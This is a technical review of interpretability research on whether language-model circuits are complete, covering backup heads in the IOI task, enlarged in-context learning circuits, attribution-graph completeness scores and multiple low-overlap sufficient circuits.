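Like the greedy search, a scan can miss heads that replace each other. If heads b and c can each take over from the name movers, ablating only one of them changes nothing, so both score 0. The analyst could test pairs, but 141 heads form 9,870 pairs, which would take nearly three hours at one second each. Repeating the scan after adding the highest-scoring heads to S takes much less computation, but it may never find b and c if neither scores well at first.

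### Adding the missing heads

The researchers then tested whether the heads they found make the circuit more complete. They ablated the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and compared how much the logit difference fell in each. This incompleteness score covers only one removed set and compares the drops rather than the values after ablation. As in the example of component A and its two backups, a circuit can match the model's drop while lacking part of the mechanism.

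| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Original circuit without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 |
| Published circuit | 0.30 |
| With the top eight from conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
| With the eight largest effects after the name movers are ablated | 0.18 |

The eight heads from conditional co-ablation close about half of the gap. The heads in the last row close more of it, although only one of them is a published backup. The researchers chose those heads by the size of their effect after the name movers were removed, without subtracting their effect in the intact model. So a lower score does not show that a researcher has found the right components, because heads that do other jobs can also bring the two falls closer together.

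*Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore adds a removal test. The researchers ablated each group of eight along with the name movers and compared the result with ablating the published backups. The logit difference differed from the published backups' result by 0.99 for their own group, 1.71 for the group with the largest effects and 1.24 for a random group. The paper calls its result a close match, which seems too strong because the random group came almost as close. The method did better on the full set of output probabilities, where its group differed from the published backups by 0.17, compared with 0.46 for the group with the largest effects and 0.47 for the random group.

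The experiments on other models give mixed support. The researchers tested eight models from six families on a task that requires repeating a sequence of random tokens. In all eight, adding the induction heads that the method selected improved the circuit more than adding random heads. In a harder comparison, the selected heads beat each model's next induction heads, which an analyst could find from attention patterns alone, in five of the eight models. In a separate test on 12 cases, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head repaired. The ranking is useful for choosing heads to study more closely, but it isn't a reliable list of everything that is missing.

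### Enlarging the circuit until the gap closes

A researcher can also keep adding heads without first deciding which ones might fail. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* takes this approach with Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 1,152 attention heads. Each prompt contains short sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for sentences about food and "bar" for sentences about animals, followed by a new sentence for the model to label. The researchers measured the margin by which the model preferred the right label, which equals the logit difference when each label is a single token.

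They began with 67 heads that their other experiments had identified and enlarged the set in stages:

1. Keep the chosen heads and replace the output of every other head at the final position with its output on another prompt that uses the same two labels.
2. Restore the model, then replace the outputs of the unchosen heads in one band of layers at a time to see where the loss comes from.
3. Ablate the heads in the important bands one by one, and add those with a clear effect on the margin.
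4. Repeat with a wider range of prompts.

Their first two screens covered 896 heads and added 12, bringing the total to 79. They then screened the upper layers again, using prompts whose labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", and added 110 more heads. The single-head ablations in the three screens take about 1,500 evaluations, or 25 minutes at one second each, although this model takes longer to run than GPT-2 small.

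| Heads kept | Margin with invented symbols | Margin with rare words |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| Chosen 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Chosen 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random 189 from the same layers | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

The paper reports that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. The table gives 49% for symbols and 59% for rare words, while replacing outputs with averages gives 60% and 77%. Random sets of heads do no better than keeping no heads, so the result depends on which heads the researchers chose, not only on how many.

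With 189 heads, the margin is more than twice that of the intact model. The researchers conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining heads there no longer lowers the margin. But removing those heads raises it, so they do affect the behaviour. Most of them lower the score of a label, much as the negative name movers lower the score of a name. By Wang and colleagues' measure, the larger circuit is less faithful than the smaller one, since the distance from the intact model's margin grew from 0.28 to 0.89 for symbols and from 0.47 to 1.26 for rare words.

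The 189 heads match the model much better when the labels are meaningful words. For these prompts, the researchers separated the part of the margin that follows the examples from the part that follows the words' meanings. The circuit kept 2.71 of the 2.87 that came from the examples, a difference within the margin of error. However, the researchers also used this kind of prompt to choose the extra 110 heads.

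Removing the set gave a clearer result in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Ablating the 189 heads lowered the margin by 0.61 for symbols and 1.00 for rare words, and ablating every head lowered it by nearly the same amounts, 0.60 and 1.00. No other group of heads at the final position could do the task after the 189 were removed.

The method replicated in two other models, finding circuits of 122 heads in SmolLM3-3B and 163 in Llama-3.2-3B. For rare words, both circuits exceeded the intact margin, by about 1.01 in SmolLM3 and 0.75 in Llama. For symbols, SmolLM3's circuit exceeded it by 0.87, while Llama's matched it almost exactly. Random sets of heads fell well short of the intact margin in both models.

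These results depend on the choice of replacement outputs. When the researchers used average outputs over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random ones. In an early version of their test, the replacement prompt used the same sentences with another pair of labels, so it still contained the right answer. With that prompt, the 79-head circuit appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 on symbols. After they corrected the mistake, the circuit scored 0.28 below the intact model.

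### The cost of a larger circuit

The 189 heads are 16% of the heads in Qwen3-4B-Base, up from 7% for the 79. The final circuits in SmolLM3 and Llama contain 21% and 24% of the heads. These shares are close to the IOI circuit's 18%, but an explanation with 189 parts is much harder to understand than one with 26. It is also much harder to test, because a circuit of 189 heads has about 8 × 10⁵⁶ subsets. Adding heads to fill a circuit's gaps therefore makes the full completeness test even less feasible.

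Some of this size may be unavoidable. No single head in Qwen contributed more than 0.2 to the margin directly, so a margin of 1.3 must come from at least seven heads. When the researchers changed the class of the new sentence, 14 heads accounted for half the direct change in the answer and 46 accounted for 80%. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* therefore describes most of its heads as members of populations and does not claim that each one is necessary.

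The screens ablate one head at a time in an otherwise intact model, so they can miss dormant backups and heads whose effects appear only in combination. In layers 22 and 23, removing the unnamed heads together lowered the margin by 0.36 for rare words, although their individual effects added up to only 0.01. In the first 20 layers, no more than four of the 640 heads had an effect above 0.02, but removing the unnamed heads as a group lowered the margin by 0.29 with the 79-head circuit. Hundreds of tiny contributions can thus add up to a gap that remains even when every individually important head has been found.

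The researchers also replaced outputs only at the final position. The heads that record which class goes with which label act at earlier positions, where every head ran normally. The circuit-only test therefore covers how the model reads this information, not how it stores it.

### The completeness score of an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic replace a model's MLPs with a separate network of features, each of which responds to a recognisable pattern. The features do not reproduce the MLPs' outputs perfectly, so the researchers add error terms to make up the difference. They then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, showing how the input tokens, features and error terms contribute to each other and to the answer.

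The graph's completeness score measures how much of this traced influence comes from parts that the graph identifies. It is the average share of each node's input that comes from tokens and features rather than error terms, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the answer.

Suppose the answer gets 80% of its input from feature X and 20% from an error term. X in turn gets half of its input from tokens and half from another error term. The answer has a weight of 1 and X has a weight of 0.8, so the score is:

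(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 67%

Only 40% of the influence on the answer can be traced all the way back to the input tokens through X. Ameisen and colleagues report this figure separately as the replacement score. It is stricter than the completeness score, which also counts the explained part of a route that an error term interrupts further back.

This calculation takes little compute because it requires no ablations. The researcher runs the model once on the prompt, holds its attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, and uses gradients to calculate the contributions. Fixing those quantities makes each contribution linear, so the researcher can add up the influence along all the routes with matrix algebra instead of testing each route separately. Training the network of features takes far more compute, but the researcher can reuse the trained network for many prompts.

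A graph can score 100% and still omit a backup. A feature that is inactive on the prompt has no contribution to trace, even if ablating another feature would activate it. Ameisen and colleagues list the role of inactive features among the limitations of their method. To find out what takes over, a researcher would have to ablate part of the model and trace the model again, which still requires choosing which part to ablate.

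Holding the attention patterns fixed can also hide components that are working normally. In IOI, the S-inhibition heads help the model by changing where the name movers attend. An attribution graph could show information about "Mary" reaching the output without showing why the name movers attended to "Mary" rather than "John". The score would not fall, because it counts only the influence that passes through the fixed attention patterns. A high score means that error terms account for little of the traced influence on that prompt, but the graph and the model could still respond differently if someone removed part of both.

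## When several circuits are each sufficient

A model might have several circuits that share few connections and can each produce the behaviour alone, so we may be wrong to assume there is one circuit to complete when we look for missing components. In the imaginary model with two sub-circuits joined by OR, the complete circuit was their union. Trained networks may have far more than two, and then it is less clear what a complete circuit would contain.

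### Two IOI circuits with few shared connections

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such circuits deliberately. They started from Yu and colleagues' search method, DiscoGP, which gives every connection an adjustable score and trains all the scores together to reduce a total penalty. Chen, Jin and colleagues added a term for overlap:

Penalty = errors + a × size + b × remaining ability + c × overlap

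The remaining ability is how well the rest of the model still does the task. The overlap term grows with the number of connections that an earlier circuit already uses, and a, b and c set the weight of each term. Each new search therefore tends to avoid the connections that earlier searches chose. In GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits for IOI:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
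| Share of the model's connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share only 96 of the 2,351 connections that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. This is very low, but about twice the 46 or so connections that two random selections of the same sizes would share. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Without the overlap term, two searches with different random starting values found circuits with an overlap of 18.5%.

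The same method found pairs of circuits for eight other sets of prompts, covering grammatical agreement and Python documentation. Their accuracy ranged from 91.3% to 100%, and their overlap from 5.1% to 11.0%. In Pythia-160M, 20 circuits for IOI shared only 39 connections, but their average accuracy was about 80%, so they are weaker examples of sufficiency.

Circuits A and B do not behave like the two routes in the OR example. Removing A from the model leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy falls to slightly below chance. If B were an independent route, the model would still work. B may need the 96 connections it shares with A, or the rest of the model may interfere with B when only A is ablated. Either way, both circuits pass the one-evaluation test of necessity even though each omits more than a thousand of the other's connections.

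Chen, Jin and colleagues distinguish their circuits from backups because they consider all the circuits active in the intact model. Their tests don't fully establish this, because running a circuit alone shows what its connections can do when everything else is set to zero, which may differ from what they do in the intact model.

### A core that keeps shrinking

If the circuits differed only in their less important parts, repeated searches should converge on a common core. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran the IOI search 20 times with the overlap term and tracked the connections used by every circuit and those used by at least one.

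| Circuits found | Connections in all of them | Connections in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 918 | 918 |
| 2 | 213 | 1,654 |
| 5 | 41 | 3,399 |
| 10 | 25 | 4,856 |
| 20 | 11 | 7,382 |

The 11 shared connections reach more than 90% accuracy on their own. An exhaustive search among them found that just three together reach 86.7%. These three form a chain from the input to the first MLP, to head 10.7, to the output.

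Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers. The chain supplies only the information that the head copies, not what determines where it attends, so the head should attend equally to every position. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once. This probably explains the result. If so, the tiny circuit counts names, and the intact model may solve the task differently.

Removing the three connections from the full model gave a surprising result:

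| Core connections removed | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of the three is needed, but removing any two makes the model usually rank the wrong name above the right one. The reason is unclear, because cutting just one link should stop a signal that travels along a chain.

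When Chen, Jin and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they no longer found accurate circuits for IOI. They did find them when the prompts used only one order of names, and they concluded that the core is not indispensable. But if the repeated name always comes second, the right answer is always the first name, and a circuit could choose it by position without detecting any repetition. These circuits may therefore be solving an easier task.

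### How the test affects the variety

The IOI circuits only had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.1 on every prompt would score 100%, although the full model averages 3.56. Stricter requirements made the circuits more alike. Chen, Jin and colleagues also used Edge Pruning, and the lowest overlap between IOI circuits rose from 6.4% when the circuits only had to separate the two names to 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every word. They argue that the stricter requirement preserves connections with no specific role in IOI. That may be true, but more circuits can also pass a test that compares only two names.

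The overlap between circuits also depends on the ablation. ACDC was run with the attention heads in different orders. When it replaced outputs with those from other prompts, the resulting circuits shared 174 of the 608 connections used in any run (29%). When it replaced them with zeros, the circuits shared 302 of 6,951 (4%). The evidence that IOI has more than one circuit is therefore stronger than the evidence that those circuits have almost nothing in common.

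### A theorem that assumes the redundancy

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also presents a theorem about low-overlap circuits. It treats the model's logits as a sum with one contribution from each connection, and makes three main assumptions:

1. Two sets of connections with little overlap have almost the same total contribution on every prompt.
2. Keeping only the connections in a circuit changes each of the full model's logits by at most δ.
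3. The full model's preferred answer leads every other answer by more than 2δ.

Under the theorem's assumptions, two circuits with little overlap give the same answers as the model. The first assumption already provides the two sets that form these circuits. Under the second, the preferred answer's logit can fall by at most δ and a rival's can rise by at most δ. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 2δ, which the third assumption ensures is too little to change the answer. The theorem shows that this kind of redundancy allows several accurate circuits, but not that any trained model has it.

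The proof tries to derive the matching pair by counting. It sorts all possible circuits of a given size into bins by their rounded contributions. If there are more circuits than bins, two circuits must share a bin, and if there are enough more, some pair in the same bin must also have little overlap. But sharing a bin only shows that two circuits agree with each other. Both could be wrong in the same way, so the proof still needs the second assumption to show that they agree with the model.

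The possible circuits don't always outnumber the bins, either. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 small has 156 removable parts, which form about 9 × 10⁴⁶ sets. One score for each of 100 prompts, rounded to only three possible values, already gives about 5 × 10⁴⁷ bins. The finer graph in the experiments has about 32,500 connections, so the counting argument could cover more prompts there, but it still wouldn't show that the matching circuits are accurate.

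### Listing every circuit in a small network

In a small enough network, no such argument is necessary, because a researcher can test every circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network has 18 connections, so it has at most 262,144 possible circuits. They ran each circuit alone and found 85 that made no errors.

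They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations consistent with its neurons' activity, for a total of 45,543. Another network of the same size had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. These counts are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

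These counts include circuits that contain other circuits, so they don't show that a network has 85 separate ways to compute XOR. The six-component example from Hadad and colleagues had 16 faithful circuits but only one of the smallest size. However, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments.

Some of the interpretations also differ very little. In one circuit, a neuron receives two signals. The first is 0 only when both of the network's inputs are 1, and the second is 1 only when both inputs are 0. The neuron can be interpreted as computing the OR of the two signals or as copying the first. These interpretations give different outputs only if the first signal is 0 and the second is 1. No input can cause that, so only an intervention could distinguish them.

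It is unclear how far the results apply to language models. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four gates, so a language model might also have fewer because it learns many tasks. But it also has far more components from which to build alternatives. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may be unnecessary for predicting or controlling the model. One accurate circuit might be enough for prediction, but someone who wants to disable a behaviour also needs to know which other circuits could still produce it.

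### All 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons

Researchers can also do exhaustive testing in a language model if they first choose a small group of components. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for questions that require two facts. For example, answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires identifying Simba and then naming Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a simpler question whose answer was Simba. He counted the answer as flipped if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

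Each group has 2¹² (4,096) subsets, and he tested all of them. The three models had 32 usable questions in total, so this took about 131,000 single-question runs.

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, questions with non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

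Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. The selected groups were often larger than necessary, since one to eight neurons were enough, depending on the question and model.

Each of these subsets can change the answer, but none is required to produce the right answer by itself, so they are not sufficient circuits in the sense used so far. If a model needs two separate parts at once, as in an AND gate, changing either part can break the behaviour, yet the model has only one sufficient circuit. The study therefore shows that several interventions can have the same effect, which is weaker than showing that several circuits are each sufficient.

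The number of such subsets also depends on how strongly the model prefers its answer. Suppose six neurons can each reduce the lead of "Scar" by 0.8. If the lead is 2, any three can flip the answer, so the six form two non-overlapping subsets. If the lead is 3.5, flipping the answer takes five neurons, and any two subsets of five must overlap. Yavuz found non-overlapping subsets in 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a lead below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. He chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

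An earlier experiment in the same study shows how a group of neurons can look important without carrying the relevant information. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B using questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect held on new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activity hardly varied between questions, so zeroing them probably removed a constant signal that the model relies on, not information about a particular city.

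Chen, Jin and colleagues also used zeros in their main experiments, which is a reason for caution about the low-overlap IOI circuits. Some connections in those circuits may supply constant signals that an average or resampled output would have preserved.

Yavuz's study is a small preprint by a single author, and its exhaustive tests cover only the 12 neurons he selected for each question. Neurons outside these 12 could produce the same change, and a subset that is minimal among the 12 may not be minimal in the whole model. He intervened only at the last position of the prompt. He identified the non-overlapping subsets from the scores of the two answers and didn't check what the model wrote after each intervention.

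### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Makou and colleagues interpret differences between circuits differently. They derived 75 circuits for copying a sequence from prompts with common words, rare words or a mixture. Circuits for different word frequencies had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. This might suggest that the model has separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

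Further tests did not support this. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one word frequency also helped with words of other frequencies. Keeping the connections found under most of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in the four larger models, much more than keeping only those found under all five. Swapping internal activity between prompts with common words and prompts with rare words did not disrupt the task. Repeating the search with new words of the same frequency also produced different circuits, which means that much of the variation seems to come from the search.

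To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two tasks used different components, and the tests found differences in both the circuits' connections and what the circuits did. This makes the negative result for word frequency more convincing, although the tests could have missed very small differences.

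Two circuits can perform well on the same prompts but work in different ways. The two chains in the OR example would pass every transfer test even if they used quite different methods. The swaps are better evidence of a shared method because they test whether the two circuits' internal signals have the same effect on the rest of the model.

The disagreement depends partly on how finely we divide the model. Circuits A and B share 4.1% of their connections but 64.2% of the components that appear in either. The higher overlap in components could mean that the circuits connect the same parts in different ways, but it is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Each circuit uses about 70% of the model's components, so two random selections of those sizes would already overlap by about 54%.

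Comparing the circuits' mistakes would help more. The intact model usually gets DoubleIO prompts right, even though both names occur twice in them. If the three-connection circuit only counts names, it should fail on these prompts. Two circuits that agree on ordinary IOI prompts but fail on different altered prompts probably do not implement the same mechanism.

### Tasks that mix mechanisms

The opposite mistake is also possible, because one circuit can combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for circuits using prompts from two tasks, addition and entity binding (remembering, for example, which object is in which box). Each circuit kept 5% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

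| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does both tasks at least as well as the separate circuits, so you can't tell from its faithfulness that it contains two mechanisms. All but 2% of its connections also appear in at least one of the separate circuits.

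They then made different versions of each task. For IOI, they varied the number of people, the sentence structure, and whether the prompts used names or letters. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on related versions, which gave 136 pairs across four tasks and three models.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
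| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence for different mechanisms within one task. When only one transfers, the harder version of the task may use the same mechanism as the easier one plus some extra steps. The 5% limit could also exclude connections that matter little for one version but more for another. Overlap is a poor guide to whether one or both circuits transfer, since its median was 55% when one did and 54% when both did.

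Rai, Geva and Yao suggest grouping prompts by which connections contribute to the answer, then finding a circuit for each group. This mostly separated the two versions in all seven difficult pairs. In four of them, the resulting circuits also each worked clearly better on a different version, while random grouping achieved this in two. But the researchers had set the number of groups in advance, and for the other pairs the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Researchers can use it to form hypotheses about where mechanisms differ, but not yet to confirm how many a task has.

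### What remains to be verified

One possible target for a complete circuit is the union of all sufficient circuits. The whole model is itself sufficient, so the union must be limited to circuits with no superfluous parts, or it would include the whole model. The 20 IOI searches do not guarantee that the circuits they find meet this condition. Together, those circuits used about 23% of the model's connections, and the last search still added 141 new ones. Showing that no connections are missing would require ruling out further such circuits among all subsets of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and the number of subsets has almost 10,000 digits.

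The common core is much smaller, and a single evaluation can show that a connection does not belong to it. If the model still works after the researcher removes the connection, everything that remains is a sufficient circuit. Every circuit in the 20 IOI searches contained the same three connections, but the model still works without any one of them, so none of the three belongs to the core. Testing every connection in GPT-2 small this way would take about nine hours at one second each. But if removing a connection breaks the model, a smaller circuit might still work without it, so confirming that the connection belongs to the core could again require an exhaustive search.

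A researcher can also describe the mechanism more coarsely, as a set of jobs that different components may do. The IOI circuit has seven classes of heads, which form 128 combinations. Comparing the circuit with the model after removing each combination would take 256 evaluations, or a little over four minutes at one second each. These comparisons could show whether the seven classes are enough to predict the effects of removing whole classes. They would not show that the list of heads in each class is complete, and they would miss mixed sets of heads like those the greedy search found.

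Comparing circuits also takes little computation once a researcher has found them. Testing all 15 circuits in each Pythia model under all five word-frequency conditions takes 75 evaluations per model, while finding the circuits for all five models took Makou and colleagues about 736 hours of GPU time. If a task mixes mechanisms, the researcher would have to test each group of prompts separately. With four groups, testing the seven IOI classes would take 1,024 evaluations, or about 17 minutes, if the grouping is correct.
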